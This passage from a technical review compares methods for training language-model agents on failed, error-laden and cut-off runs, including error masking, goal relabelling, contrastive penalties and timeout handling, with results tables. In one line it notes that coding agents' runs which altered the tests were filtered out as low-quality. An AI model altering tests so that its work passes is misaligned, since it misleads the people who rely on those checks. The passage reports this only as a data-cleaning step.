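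| Model and training order | Without error masking (%) | With error masking (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, easy tasks first | 40.2 | 42.2 |
| 8B, mixed order | 39.4 | 41.8 |
| 32B, easy tasks first | 50.4 | 52.6 |
| 32B, mixed order | 48.8 | 51.8 |

A two-point gain is only ten problems, so any one of these differences could be due to chance. But masking helped in all four comparisons, which makes a small real benefit likely. Tao and colleagues also say that masking reduces wrong fixes and searches in the wrong place, but for this comparison they report only the overall success rate, which doesn't establish that.

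They also prevented some errors from entering the log. The larger model often tried to view lines beyond the end of a file, so they changed the viewing tool to trim such requests. This reduced the average run from 66.6 turns to 62.5. Removing a task-list tool that the model used badly shortened runs by a similar amount and raised the share of usable runs from 27% to 30%, though they measured these shares on only 100 tasks, so the gain amounts to three runs. Still, repairing a tool is simpler than masking the errors it causes, and the trained agent benefits from the repair too.

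### Runs that found the right file but did not fix the bug

A run that fails its tests may still contain a good search for the bug. Tao and colleagues added about 4,000 runs in which the agent had found every file that needed changing but had not fixed the problem. They compared three training sets for the 8B model:

| Training set | Runs | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All runs that passed the tests | 14,600 | 40.4 |
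| After removing low-quality runs, such as those that altered the tests | 14,100 | 41.0 |
| After adding the partly successful runs | 18,100 | 42.2 |

The added runs show the model how to find a bug but not how to fix it correctly. Error masking catches few of the bad fixes, because a wrong edit usually produces no error message. The 1.2-point gain suggests that the good searches helped more than the bad fixes hurt. But the gain is only six problems, and the training set also grew by 28%, so some of the gain could come from having more data.

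A natural refinement would be to train on each of these runs only up to the point where the agent finds the files. This would treat the wrong fix as CARF treats the bad part of a robot's run, but without the added penalty. It would also discard any sensible testing that came after the wrong fix.

### Error-free, unmasked and masked training compared

SWE-Lego's comparison shows the effect of masking errors, but not whether runs with errors are better training data than runs without them. Ouyang and colleagues tested both, using agents that analyse satellite data by writing Python code that calls specialised tools. They trained the agents on only 12 tasks and tested them on 176 others.

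Ouyang and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B hints to help it produce 100 successful runs for each training task, then removed the hints from the training transcripts. Many of these runs included mistakes that the model later corrected. The researchers trained one version of each agent on every action in the runs. For a second version, they masked actions that caused a program error or broke a rule of the task. They trained a third version on the same number of error-free runs, for which people had checked the code and Qwen3-32B had written the reasoning.

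| Model and training | Tasks solved (%) | Actions that caused an error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, before training | 31.8 | 45.8 |
| 4B, error-free runs | 33.5 | 57.4 |
| 4B, runs with errors, unmasked | 37.5 | 36.9 |
| 4B, runs with errors, masked | 41.5 | 31.6 |
| 8B, before training | 19.3 | 53.1 |
| 8B, error-free runs | 35.2 | 57.8 |
| 8B, runs with errors, unmasked | 44.9 | 23.7 |
| 8B, runs with errors, masked | 46.6 | 18.0 |

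Training on error-free runs made the agents more error-prone than before, probably because those runs contained no error messages, so the agents did not learn to recover from a first mistake and made more. This is a standard weakness of behaviour cloning, because a clone's mistakes lead it into situations that its demonstrators never reached.

However, the error-free runs may have differed in other ways. If people checked one correct program per task and reused it with different written reasoning, those 100 runs contained much less variety than 100 independent attempts. A better control would use runs from the same model that happened to contain no errors.

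The comparison between masked and unmasked training is better controlled because both versions used the same runs. Masking reduced errors by 5.3 and 5.7 percentage points. Its effect on success is less certain, since the gains of 4.0 and 1.7 points amount to only seven and three tasks.

Agents trained without masking scored slightly higher on some measures of agreement with the reference sequence of tools. The 8B agent used 62.5% of the reference tools when trained without masking and 61.4% when trained with it, although it solved more tasks with masking.

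Ouyang and colleagues then applied a similar mask in reinforcement learning. Their method is based on an algorithm called GRPO, in which the model makes several attempts at the same task. Every action in an attempt normally gets the same advantage, based on how the attempt's score compares with the group's average. Training can therefore reinforce mistakes in a successful attempt, or discourage the actions that rescued an attempt that succeeded slowly. They set the advantage of these actions to zero. This raised the 4B model's success rate from 63.1% to 65.9%, or five more tasks, and reduced the share of actions that caused an error from 7.7% to 6.1%.

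### A test in which the unmasked agent did better

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-Based Agents with Synthetic Self-Reflected Trajectories and Partial Masking*, got a more mixed result. They first trained LLaMA2-7B on half of a set of expert runs. As this agent attempted the remaining tasks, a larger model, Qwen1.5-110B, judged each action after seeing its result. If it judged an action wrong, it wrote a reflection and a corrected action, and the attempt continued from there. Chen and colleagues kept 708 successful attempts that contained corrections.

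They added these attempts to the expert runs and trained LLaMA2-7B again from the beginning, with and without masking the actions the larger model had labelled as wrong. The tests covered online shopping (WebShop), household tasks (ALFWorld) and science experiments (SciWorld). "Familiar" tasks resemble those in the training data. A reward of 1 means complete success.

| Test set | Expert runs only | With corrected runs, unmasked | With corrected runs, masked |
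|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 0.555 | 0.595 | 0.618 |
| ALFWorld, familiar | 0.702 | 0.816 | 0.716 |
| ALFWorld, new | 0.667 | 0.719 | 0.719 |
| SciWorld, familiar | 0.656 | 0.620 | 0.664 |
| SciWorld, new | 0.541 | 0.576 | 0.660 |

Masking was very slightly better on average, but the unmasked agent solved about 14 more of the 140 familiar ALFWorld tasks. Chen and colleagues suggest that ALFWorld tolerates wrong actions, so an agent that has learned to make some of them may explore more widely. That explanation fits the contrast with WebShop, where buying the wrong product ends the task, but it doesn't explain why the unmasked agent's advantage disappeared on the new ALFWorld tasks.

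The way each study detected errors may also matter. Ouyang and colleagues masked actions that had caused an error message or broken an explicit rule, and Tao and colleagues also relied on error messages. Chen and colleagues instead used a model to judge which actions were mistakes. In ALFWorld, an agent looking for a mug has to open cupboards that turn out to be empty, and a model might call this a mistake even though opening them was reasonable. Masking such actions would remove good examples of searching. Nobody has checked how often this happened, but the models that Fan and colleagues tested had trouble separating errors from reasonable steps that achieved little.

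Chance is another plausible explanation. The corrected runs made up only about a fifth of the training data, and the mask affected only some of their steps. Small differences between two training runs could produce a ten-point swing on one test set and none on its closest counterpart. Repeating the training with different random seeds would help settle this.

The studies disagree less about whether to include corrected mistakes at all. Adding the 708 corrected runs without a mask raised the average reward from 0.624 to 0.665. Doubling the number of expert runs instead raised it only to 0.636, so more data alone does not explain the gain. In Ouyang and colleagues' 8B model, using runs with errors instead of error-free runs added 9.7 points, and masking the errors added another 1.7. In the 4B model, each change added four points. Examples of recovery therefore seem to matter at least as much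 as the mask, although only small models have been tested this way.

### What failed steps do when they stay in view

Error masking changes what a model learns to write, but it leaves failed steps in the transcript. The trained agent's own mistakes also stay in its transcript and can influence every later action. Wang, An and colleagues (2026) measured the size of this effect in *The Cost of Failure*.

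Agents' success rates were negatively correlated with the share of the transcript taken up by failed actions and the resulting error messages. Qwen3-8B solved 40.1% of ALFWorld tasks when this share was zero, between 11.7% and 16.7% when it was above zero but below 40%, and 6.7% when it was 40% or more. Other models showed similar gaps. On ALFWorld, GPT-5.1 succeeded in 80.5% of runs without an error and 33.3% of runs with one.

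These gaps don't show that the failed text caused the later failures. Agents make more errors on hard tasks and are less likely to complete them. An agent that can't find a solution also keeps trying until it reaches the step limit, which gives it more chances to make errors.

To separate the effect of failed actions in the transcript from the difficulty of the task, Wang, An and colleagues paused ALFWorld runs a quarter or halfway through and edited the transcript. They inserted one, two or three failed actions with their error messages, none of which changed the simulated house. For comparison, they instead inserted the same number of neutral turns, matched in token count. The agent then continued from the same situation with the same number of actions left. The table gives the change in success rate, in percentage points, compared with an unedited transcript.

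| Point of insertion | Turns inserted | Failed turns | Neutral turns | Extra cost of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the way | 1 | −4.7 | −0.9 | 3.8 |
| A quarter of the way | 2 | −5.7 | −3.8 | 1.9 |
| A quarter of the way | 3 | −8.2 | −5.6 | 2.6 |
| Halfway | 1 | −4.3 | −2.3 | 2.0 |
| Halfway | 2 | −6.0 | −3.0 | 3.0 |
| Halfway | 3 | −8.8 | −5.9 | 2.9 |

The content of the failed turns therefore accounted for a drop of 1.9 to 3.8 points. The gap in the correlation was more than 20 points, which suggests that most of it has other causes. The drop due to content did not grow steadily with the number of failed turns. With three failed turns, about two-thirds of the total drop came from adding that much text, whatever its content.

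The results were stable when the researchers repeated the insertions at the quarter point. Over three repetitions, one failed turn lowered success by 4.6 points on average, and one neutral turn lowered it by 0.9. The repetitions used the same tasks, so they don't show how much the effect would vary on other tasks.

Deleting the latest failed turn from the transcript instead raised success by 2.0 to 2.5 points, and deleting the latest two raised it by 13.6 to 20.0. These results are harder to interpret because deletion also shortens the transcript, and the researchers had no neutral deletions for comparison. The second result also comes only from runs with at least two failures. Some of those agents may have been stuck repeating an invalid action, and deleting the repetitions could have broken the loop.

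The insertion test used one small model in one environment, and the inserted errors were unrelated to the agent's own plans, so it does not show that developers should delete every error from an agent's transcript. A real error message in a coding task often identifies the faulty line, and Ouyang and colleagues' results suggest that agents can learn to use such messages. Researchers could next insert failures into the transcripts of agents trained with and without error masking, to test whether practice at recovering reduces the harm.

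### Rewarding agents for valid calls

If failed text harms later decisions, an agent could benefit from making fewer errors. Wang, An and colleagues tried to achieve this with reinforcement learning that rewards both completing the task and making valid calls, meaning actions that the tool or environment can carry out. Like Ouyang and colleagues, they compare several attempts at the same task. They compute one advantage from success and another from the share of valid calls, then combine them:

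A = (1 − λ) × A_success + λ × A_valid

The weight λ was 0.17 on ALFWorld and 0.5 elsewhere. If every attempt at a task fails, A_success is zero for all of them, so a model trained on success alone learns nothing from the group. A_valid is still higher for the attempts with fewer invalid calls.

The method was tested in six settings, with two model sizes on each of three kinds of task: ALFWorld, mathematics problems solved with code, and questions about charts. It raised the success rate by 3.3 to 10.0 points over training on success alone, and reduced the share of the transcript taken up by failures by between 26.5% and 67.7%. The largest gain was for Qwen3-8B on ALFWorld, where the success rate rose from 31.2% to 41.2%. Over three repetitions of the training, the averages were 31.2% and 41.4%, so this gain is unlikely to be due to chance. But training on success alone was a weak baseline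 here, because it had not improved on the untrained model's 31.4%.

The way the two rewards are combined also affects the results. Adding them together before comparing the attempts gave Qwen3-8B a success rate of only 33.6% on ALFWorld. For the smaller Qwen3-4B, the same method increased the share of failed text from 23.7% to 36.1%, whereas calculating a separate advantage for each reward and then combining the advantages reduced it to 10.1%.

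The larger a setting's relative reduction in failed text, the larger its gain in success. This is again a correlation, because training changed the agents' behaviour as well as their transcripts, and an agent that understands a task better will make fewer invalid calls and succeed more often. The insertion test is therefore better evidence that failed text does harm. The training results show that rewarding valid calls can help, but they don't establish why.

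A reward for valid calls could also discourage useful actions. In a test on chart questions, accuracy fell when λ was too large. If a coding agent's reward counted every program error as an invalid call, it would penalise running a script to reproduce a bug. The reward would need the exception that Tao and colleagues made for their mask.

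## Agents trained on runs that failed outright

Developers who train an agent on recorded runs usually keep only the successful ones. They have a strong model attempt each task several times, then they check the results automatically and train a smaller model to imitate the attempts that passed. Researchers call this rejection sampling fine-tuning. It needs only one outcome label per run, but it leaves out every task the strong model never solved, and these are mostly the hard ones.

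### What success-only filtering costs

*From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) reports that two strong models found no passing fix for 70.2% and 64.7% of the tasks in SWE-Gym, a collection of real software bugs for training coding agents. A student model trained only on either model's successes would learn nothing from about two-thirds of the tasks.

Lan, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning*, found a similar gap in the shopping benchmark WebShop. GPT-4 solved about 35% of the training tasks. A small model trained on those successful runs, then practised on all the tasks and added its own successes to the data, but roughly half of the remaining tasks stayed unsolved. In many of them, it bought something from the first page of results even if nothing there fitted the request. GPT-4 had sometimes correctly moved on to the next page but then failed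 for another reason, so filtering out its failed runs had removed the examples the small model needed.

The survey *Terminal Agents* (2026) raises the same concern about agents that work in a command line. Failed installations and abandoned repairs show more directly how to recover than the final successful commands do. Reinforcement learning that rewards only success also loses the hardest tasks as training data, because of the all-failed groups described in the previous section.

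Adding the failed runs unchanged doesn't solve this. Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026), in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on runs by a stronger coding agent and tested it on SWE-bench Verified:

| Training data | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 7.0 |
| 5,000 failed runs | 28.5 |
| 5,000 successful runs | 30.9 |
| Both | 28.5 |

Training on a mixture of successful and failed runs gave worse results than training on the successful runs alone, although the mixture was twice as large. But training on only the failed runs still raised the score by more than 21 points, so most of the benefit came from imitating a stronger agent, whether or not it had succeeded. A gain from failed runs is evidence of learning from failure only if it is larger than the gain from the same agent's successful runs.

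### Recovering the hard tasks

Lan and colleagues look for the useful parts of GPT-4's failed runs by restarting a small model from several points along each one. If the small model fails from the beginning but succeeds from step 5, the first five steps were probably helpful, and it trains on them together with its own successful ending. If it succeeds from step 5 but fails from step 10, GPT-4 probably made a mistake in between, and the small model trains on a recovery from step 10 if it manages one in a later trial. This raised its success rate on WebShop to 62%, compared with 53.6% for training only on successful runs and 35.6% for GPT-4 itself. The method needs no judge, but the environment must be able to restart from any point, and a single lucky trial can make a bad step look helpful.

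*From Patches to Trajectories* instead creates new successful runs for the hard tasks. Each SWE-Gym bug comes with the developers' own fix. A language model breaks this fix into the facts an agent would have to discover and the steps it would have to take. A strong model then works on the bug without seeing the fix, and a program generates several possible continuations of up to ten steps. The program may rewrite one step to steer a continuation towards the next undiscovered fact, but it rejects the rewrite if the new step mentions a file or conclusion that the run has not yet uncovered. It keeps the shortest continuation that makes enough progress, and the finished fix must pass the tests.

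With Qwen2.5-Coder-32B as the student and Qwen3-Coder-480B as the strong model, the results on SWE-bench Verified were:

| Training data | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary successful runs | 39.6 |
| Constructed runs, same number | 42.4 |
| All constructed runs | 50.4 |

The paper attributes the last 8.0 points to the hard tasks that ordinary filtering loses. But the smaller set was a random sample of the constructed runs, so it should already have included hard tasks. The larger set added more runs as well as more hard tasks, and the comparison can't separate their effects. A cleaner test would compare equal numbers of constructed runs from tasks the strong model could solve and tasks it couldn't.

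The total gain is still large, at 7.0 to 10.8 points across two students, two strong models and two benchmarks. It doesn't come from a stronger teacher, because the ordinary runs came from the same models. It depends on the developers' fix, which is unavailable for a bug that nobody has solved. Removing the check on unsupported steps lowered the result from 50.4% to 43.2%.

*FailForge* (2026) also constructs new verified runs for tasks on which every attempt failed, using a diagnosis of the whole failure. It avoids judging single steps because, in a large codebase, a mistake's effect may appear only much later, when the tests run. Neither method trains on the failed run itself.

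### Writing a recovery for a failed tool call

An agent trained only on runs in which every tool works may not know what to do when one fails. In *PALADIN*, Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) inserted tool failures, such as timeouts and malformed replies, into runs from ToolBench, a set of tasks that agents solve by calling online services. They cut each run off at the failure and had GPT-5 write the rest, in which the agent might retry the call, switch to another tool, or stop and report the problem. This produced more than 50,000 runs. The training loss has an extra term for the text of the recovery.

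The agent also gets help during use. When a tool fails, a program finds the most similar of about 55 stored failures and supplies the matching recovery. The table shows the percentage of failures from which each agent recovered:

| Model | Trained on successes only | PALADIN without the stored recoveries | Full PALADIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 12B | 32.8 | 61.4 | 89.7 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | 33.5 | 73.3 | 94.7 |
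| AM-Thinking V1 | 51.4 | 81.2 | 96.1 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 49.2 | 48.6 | 79.8 |

The stored recoveries account for 15 to 31 points. Without them, training on failures still helped three of the models a lot, but Llama did no better than when trained on successes alone.

GPT-5 may be responsible for much of the remaining gain. It wrote the recoveries, simulated the tools during the test and graded the results against a list of expected recovery strategies. A student could score well by learning which recoveries GPT-5 rates highly, even if real tools would respond differently. Vuddanti and colleagues also didn't train a student on GPT-5 runs that contained no failures, so their results don't separate the effect of the failures from the effect of learning from GPT-5. They report that the method works on unfamiliar errors, but most of the recovery rates they give as evidence are identical to those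 from the ordinary test.

### Finding a goal that the run did achieve

Ding (2026), in *AgentHER*, uses relabelling, which keeps the failed run as it is and changes the request. One of Ding's examples is an agent that compares seven suppliers and finds one just above the user's price limit. Suppose the limit was $10 and the cheapest supplier charged $10.40. The method has four stages:

1. A failure detector classes the run as a broken constraint, which is a minor fault. It would discard a run with invented observations or contradictory reasoning.
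2. A second program lists what the run established, in this case seven prices and the cheapest supplier.
3. GPT-4o-mini writes a goal that fits, such as "Compare seven suppliers and report the cheapest". Qwen2.5-72B then checks whether the run achieves it. Both models must give a confidence of at least 0.5, and GPT-4o-mini gets up to three attempts.
4. The new goal and the original run become a training example.

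"Open a supplier's website" would also describe something this run achieved, but it would teach the agent to visit seven suppliers when asked to open one page. Ding tries to prevent this by instructing GPT-4o-mini to make the new goal as complex as the original. But the formal acceptance test checks only whether the observations support the goal and whether the judges think the run achieves it, so avoiding trivial goals depends mainly on GPT-4o-mini following its instructions. The accepted goals covered 14 of 18 task types, compared with 11 for the successful runs, which suggests that they were varied but doesn't measure their difficulty.

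A goal normally has to pass both judges, but if none does, a fallback rule can accept one that GPT-4o-mini supports with a confidence of only 0.4. On WebArena, human raters still found 97.1% of a sample of accepted goals valid, compared with 94.1% when only one judge checked them.

Ding tested the method on 200 WebArena tasks that the training runs had not covered. The results for Qwen2.5-7B were:

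| Training data | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Successful runs only | 17.8 |
| With failed runs given random goals | 20.4 |
| With relabelled runs, imitation only | 24.0 |
| With relabelled runs, full method | 26.5 |

The full method adds a preference step, which trains the model to favour a run paired with its new goal over the same run paired with its old one. The success-only baseline had no such step, so the fairer comparison is between 17.8% and 24.0%. Even training with random goals beat training on successful runs alone by 2.6 points, so part of the gain doesn't depend on finding the right goal and may come from extra practice at using websites.

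The judges were stronger than GPT-3.5, which produced the runs, but they wrote only the goals and left the actions unchanged. GPT-4o, which is stronger than the model that wrote the goals, also improved from 22.3% to 29.9%. Imitation of a stronger model is therefore a less likely explanation here than in PALADIN.

Relabelling helped most with runs that were unfinished or broke a constraint, adding 11.0 and 9.6 points respectively. It added only 2.0 points for runs that ended in tool errors, because a crash leaves little to build a new goal from. A written recovery seems more useful for those runs.

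### Penalising only the part that failed

Contrastive methods use a failed run as a bad example, whereas relabelling treats it as a good example of something else. *Trial and Error* (2024) pairs an agent's failed run with an expert's successful run on the same task, then trains the agent to make the successful run more probable relative to the failed one. In Ding's tests, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's success rate from 17.8% to 21.0%. Lan and colleagues object that the method treats every action in the failed run as bad. If an agent takes nine sensible steps and then buys the wrong product, training can make the sensible steps less likely too, apart from any opening steps that the two runs share.

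*Learning to Persist in Visual Search* (Sarch, Wu and colleagues, 2026) limits the penalty to the part that failed. The models answer questions about small details in large images by zooming in on one region at a time. When a model gives a wrong answer during training, a program removes the answer and the reasoning just before it but keeps the earlier zooms. It then inserts a sentence saying that the evidence is not yet decisive and forces the model to zoom again. The program repeats this until the model answers correctly or runs out of turns.

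For example, a model looking for the colour of a cyclist's bag might zoom in on two regions and wrongly answer "red". After the program makes it continue, it zooms in on a third region and correctly answers "blue". Training rewards the continued run, including all the zooms the model chose. The wrong answer becomes a separate training example, in which the loss covers only the removed reasoning and the word "red". This example masks the first two zooms because they also belong to the successful run, and penalising them would partly cancel their reward. CARF, the robot method described earlier, also limits its penalty to the segment that caused the failure.

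On the hardest questions in the VisualProbe benchmark, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 66.0% with this method and 50.0% with ordinary reinforcement learning. Most of that gain came from making the model continue, since it still scored 65.1% without the penalty on failed answers. The penalty mattered more on the easy questions, and it raised overall accuracy from 67.8% to 70.3%. The method also trains the model to judge whether to accept its answer or keep looking, and removing that training lowered overall accuracy to 66.6%.

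Sarch and colleagues don't report what happens if the penalty also covers the shared zooms. When they trained the model to produce the inserted sentence, which they normally mask, overall accuracy fell to 63.7% and training became unstable, probably because the model would not have written that sentence itself.

The training doesn't need a stronger model, because it checks answers against a known solution. But the persistence it teaches can be wasteful. The trained model returned to a region without learning anything new in 63.2% of its runs, and repeated a failed action in 45.2%. With ordinary reinforcement learning, these figures were 1.9% and 1.6%.

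### Second attempts that can see the first

*FC-SWE* (Liufu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also lets a coding agent continue after its fix fails the tests, but restores the original code before the second attempt. The agent can see copies of the failed fix and the test output, but the training loss excludes these copies.

Each attempt keeps its own reward, so a successful second attempt doesn't turn the first into a success. The advantage compares each attempt's reward with the average reward of all the other attempts on the same bug. Suppose two of eight first attempts and one of six second attempts succeed, making three successes in 14 attempts. A successful attempt then has an advantage of 1 − 2/13 = 0.85 before scaling, and a failed one has 0 − 3/13 = −0.23.

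They trained Qwen3.5-4B in several ways and tested it on SWE-bench Verified. Every version could see the failed fix and test output on its second attempt:

| Training | Solved on first attempt (%) | Solved within two (%) | Recovery after a failed first attempt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9 | 36.3 | 11.6 |
| Independent attempts | 38.9 | 48.5 | 15.7 |
| Second attempts without failure context | 40.4 | 47.9 | 12.6 |
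| Second attempts with failure context | 41.7 | 52.8 | 19.0 |

Practising second attempts was not enough. The model learned to use the information about its failure only when that information was present during training.

Another test compared these second attempts with fresh ones that had no information about the failure. The untrained model recovered more often from a fresh start (13.7%) than with the failure in context (11.6%), and so did the model trained on independent attempts (18.6% against 15.7%). This fits the insertion experiment in the previous section, where failed actions in the transcript lowered success. After training with failure context, the model instead recovered more often with the failure in context (19.0%) than from a fresh start (17.0%). This advantage depended on the test output, since recovery fell to 15.7% when the model was given only the failed fix.

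The model trained on independent attempts does best over two attempts when it starts the second from scratch. It then solves about 50.3% of the problems within two attempts, which narrows its gap with FC-SWE to 2.5 percentage points. Nearly all of the remaining gap comes from FC-SWE's better first attempts.

The rewards come from tests, so a stronger teacher can't explain these results. But during evaluation the agent received output from the benchmark's own tests, which a developer fixing a new bug may not have. The researchers repeated the evaluations with different random seeds but did not repeat the training, so chance differences between trained models could explain some of the smaller gaps.

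### Planted mistakes and the need for masking

*Physics of Language Models* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier experiment, controlled every mistake in the training data. The researchers trained models from scratch on computer-generated word problems about quantities such as the number of backpacks in a school. Before each step of a solution, a program sometimes inserted the name of a quantity that the model couldn't calculate yet, followed by a marker retracting it. All the models trained on the same amount of text, so those whose data included planted mistakes saw fewer problems.

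The table gives accuracy on the hardest problems in one of the test sets. These needed 23 operations, while the training problems needed at most 15.

| Chance of a planted mistake before each step | Mistakes not masked (%) | Mistakes masked (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.3 | – |
| 0.2 | 88.3 | 90.9 |
| 0.5 | 94.5 | 93.2 |

The planted mistakes greatly improved accuracy, and masking them made little difference. With mistakes planted at a rate of 0.2, the unmasked model took back a step fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average. The correct continuation was still the most common one in its training data, and the program had chosen the wrong quantities at random. A model that picks the most probable continuation therefore mostly avoids the mistakes, much as the chess models in the opening section avoided their players' random blunders.

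When a model had first learned from error-free solutions, fine-tuning a small number of added parameters on the planted mistakes afterwards did not teach it to correct itself, with or without masking. Fine-tuning all its parameters did, but it required about as much text as the original training.

Agents' mistakes differ from these in ways that make masking more useful. A strong model may make the same mistake on many runs, so the most common action can be wrong. A failed run may contain no correction. Some actions, such as buying the wrong product, can also do damage that a marker can't undo. The agent in the previous section that did better without masking was tested in ALFWorld, where opening the wrong cupboard does little harm.

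Later tests on coding agents suggest that masking helps more with failed runs than with successful ones. Slinko and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 mark harmful steps. Masking those steps in the failed runs raised the score of agents trained on the mixed set from 28.5% to 32.2%, 1.3 points above training on the successful runs alone (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 2.3). When they also masked harmful steps in the successful runs, the score was only 29.4%. One possible reason is that an agent usually corrects its mistakes in a run that succeeds, which makes those runs more like Ye and colleagues' data. Another is that Claude's labels were unreliable. In a check against human labels, it found only 28% of the harmful steps, and 40% of the steps it flagged were not harmful.

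*From Patches to Trajectories* also tested SWE-Lego's method of masking steps that produce error messages, using only successful runs. The masking added between 0 and 1.0 points across eight comparisons.

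## Timeouts, cut-off runs and runs that were never graded

Many runs in a log end without a result because the agent used up its time, steps or tokens, or because the computer running the task crashed. When a limit ends a run before it succeeds or fails, researchers call this truncation. (The tool timeouts that PALADIN inserted are different, because the agent could carry on after them.)

A coding agent that runs out of steps may have fixed the bug long before and kept testing, been one edit away from a fix, or been opening the same file over and over. If all three kinds of run score zero in the log, a trainer can't distinguish them from runs in which the agent submitted a wrong fix.

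### What a timeout does to an estimate of value

The problem is easiest to see in methods that learn values. The value of a situation is the total reward an agent can expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) analysed how time limits distort estimates of this value.

Suppose a simulated robot earns a reward of 1 for each step it stays upright, and each step's reward counts 0.99 times as much as the last. If the robot stayed upright forever, its value would be 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100.

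A learning program can't wait for an endless sum. After each step, it moves its estimate towards a target y, which it computes from the reward r and its current estimate v(s′) for the next situation:

- y = r, if the run ended there
- y = r + 0.99 × v(s′), otherwise

If the robot fell over, it can earn no more reward, so a target of 1 is correct. If the program stopped the run just to start a new one while the robot was still upright, the target should be 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100, but treating the timeout as an ending still gives 1. Pardo and colleagues correct this by using the first line only when the environment ended the run, as in a fall, and the second line for timeouts.

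Without the correction, the same situation sometimes gets the high target and sometimes the low one, and the estimate settles between them. In the simplest case, the robot stands still, its situation never changes, and a timeout ends the run every 100 steps. The estimate then satisfies v = 1 + 0.99 × 0.99 × v, where the second 0.99 is the share of steps that don't end the run. This gives v ≈ 50, half the true value. With a limit of 1,000 steps, the estimate would be 91.

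Pardo and colleagues tested the correction on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Trained in runs of only 200 steps, the robot learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. In a grid navigation task, an agent without the correction learned much more slowly as its store of past experience grew, but with the correction the size of the store made almost no difference.

To apply the correction, a developer has to know which runs timed out. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) multiplies the estimate of future reward by a flag that is 0 at a true ending and 1 otherwise, including at timeouts. It also warns that researchers often don't document how they handle time limits. Gymnasium, a widely used software interface for such tasks, now reports "terminated" and "truncated" separately, and datasets in the related Minari format store both marks. In an older log with a single "done" mark,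 a developer can only guess from the run's length. A run of exactly 1,000 steps probably timed out, but the robot could also have fallen on the last step.

The correction is wrong if the time limit is part of the task. In another of Pardo and colleagues' tests, Hopper had 300 steps to travel as far as possible. An agent that could see the remaining time learned to leap forward at the end and fall, because it had no later steps to lose. The run does end at the limit here, so the same position is worth less near the end, and the agent needs to know how much time is left.

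### Leaving over-long answers out of the loss

GRPO, the group-comparison algorithm from the section on computer-use and coding agents, doesn't estimate future reward, so the developer has no estimate to add when an attempt is cut off. The developer has to count the attempt as a failure, ignore it or grade whatever it produced.

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describes two alternatives to counting a cut-off answer as a failure. Its 32-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 otherwise. By default, an answer that hit the length limit got a punitive reward, which could penalise sound reasoning just for being long. One of the alternatives, "overlong filtering", masks these answers.

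"Soft overlong punishment" instead adds a penalty that grows with length. For an answer of n tokens, the penalty is

- 0, if n is at most 16,384
- (16,384 − n) / 4,096, if n is between 16,384 and 20,480
- −1, if n is above 20,480

A correct answer of 18,432 tokens therefore earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and one that finishes exactly at the limit earns nothing.

On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, filtering raised the score from 30% to 36%. Another change raised it to 38%, and adding the soft punishment raised it to 41%. Each change was added to the previous ones, so the gain from each might differ in another order. Each score averages 32 attempts per problem, which reduces the noise from sampling but not from differences between training runs.

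*VL Norm* (2025) found no benefit from filtering or soft punishment when training a smaller model on an arithmetic puzzle. Filtering produced the longest answers of all the methods compared, probably because it removed the penalty for over-long answers. Soft punishment produced the shortest, which seems to have limited the model's exploration and lowered its score.

### Coding agents that run out of steps

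*DeepSWE* (2025), from Together AI and the Agentica team, extended filtering to agents that take many steps. It trained Qwen3-32B to fix software bugs and masked every run that filled the model's context, reached the step limit or took more than 20 minutes to generate.

DAPO's filter keeps good reasoning from being penalized, but Together AI was mainly concerned about undeserved rewards. An agent might fix the bug in its first ten steps, fail to notice, and edit unrelated files until time ran out. If its code still passed the tests, training would reinforce the aimless editing too. When such runs are masked, an agent earns a reward only if it decides to submit. In a comparison on a 14-billion-parameter model, masking prevented or delayed a collapse in the training reward.

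*SWE-Master* (2026) takes the opposite approach and rewards some cut-off runs. Early in its training, about 20% of runs hit a limit and scored zero, and the average reward fell until training collapsed. When the researchers tested the code these runs left behind, they found that 24.3% of them, or about 5% of all runs, had solved the problem. The agents had often kept testing a fix that already worked, or had written tests so strict that their own fix couldn't pass.

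The researchers changed the procedure so that a program submits the agent's current code when a limit ends the run. A working fix submitted this way earns 0.5 instead of 1. They also record why each run stopped, and mask runs in which the software environment failed to start, since the agent didn't cause the failure. After every turn, they show the agent how many turns remain, much as Pardo and colleagues recommend for tasks with a real time limit.

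Other projects handle cut-off runs differently. *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026) trains agents to research questions online, and *ScienceIDE* (2026) trains them on scientific code. Both mask cut-off runs but still count them in the group's average. *RUBAS* (2026), a method for training safer agents, scores every unfinished run −0.5 because its grading rubric isn't reliable for incomplete runs.

To see how these choices differ, suppose an agent tries to fix a bug eight times. It submits two correct fixes and three wrong ones, and runs out of steps on the other three attempts. One of those three had a working fix in place when it was cut off. The table shows each attempt's advantage over the group's average, before any scaling.

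| Treatment of cut-off runs | Correct submission | Wrong submission | Cut off, fix works | Cut off, no working fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of zero | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Masked but counted in the average | +0.75 | −0.25 | no effect | no effect |
| Masked and left out of the average | +0.60 | −0.40 | no effect | no effect |
| Graded, with half credit | +0.69 | −0.31 | +0.19 | −0.31 |

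Frequent truncation can also be a sign that the agent's tools don't suit it. *FrogNano* (Kim, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found that about 96% of a 4-billion-parameter model's runs reached the turn limit when it had to use complicated tools and a special "finish" command. The researchers then gave it simpler tools and ended the run whenever it replied without calling a tool. Its success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 8.3% to 37.2% before any further training, whereas a much larger model scored 66.5% with either setup. Masking would have discarded nearly all of the small model's original runs without fixing the cause.

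### Does masking teach agents to dawdle?

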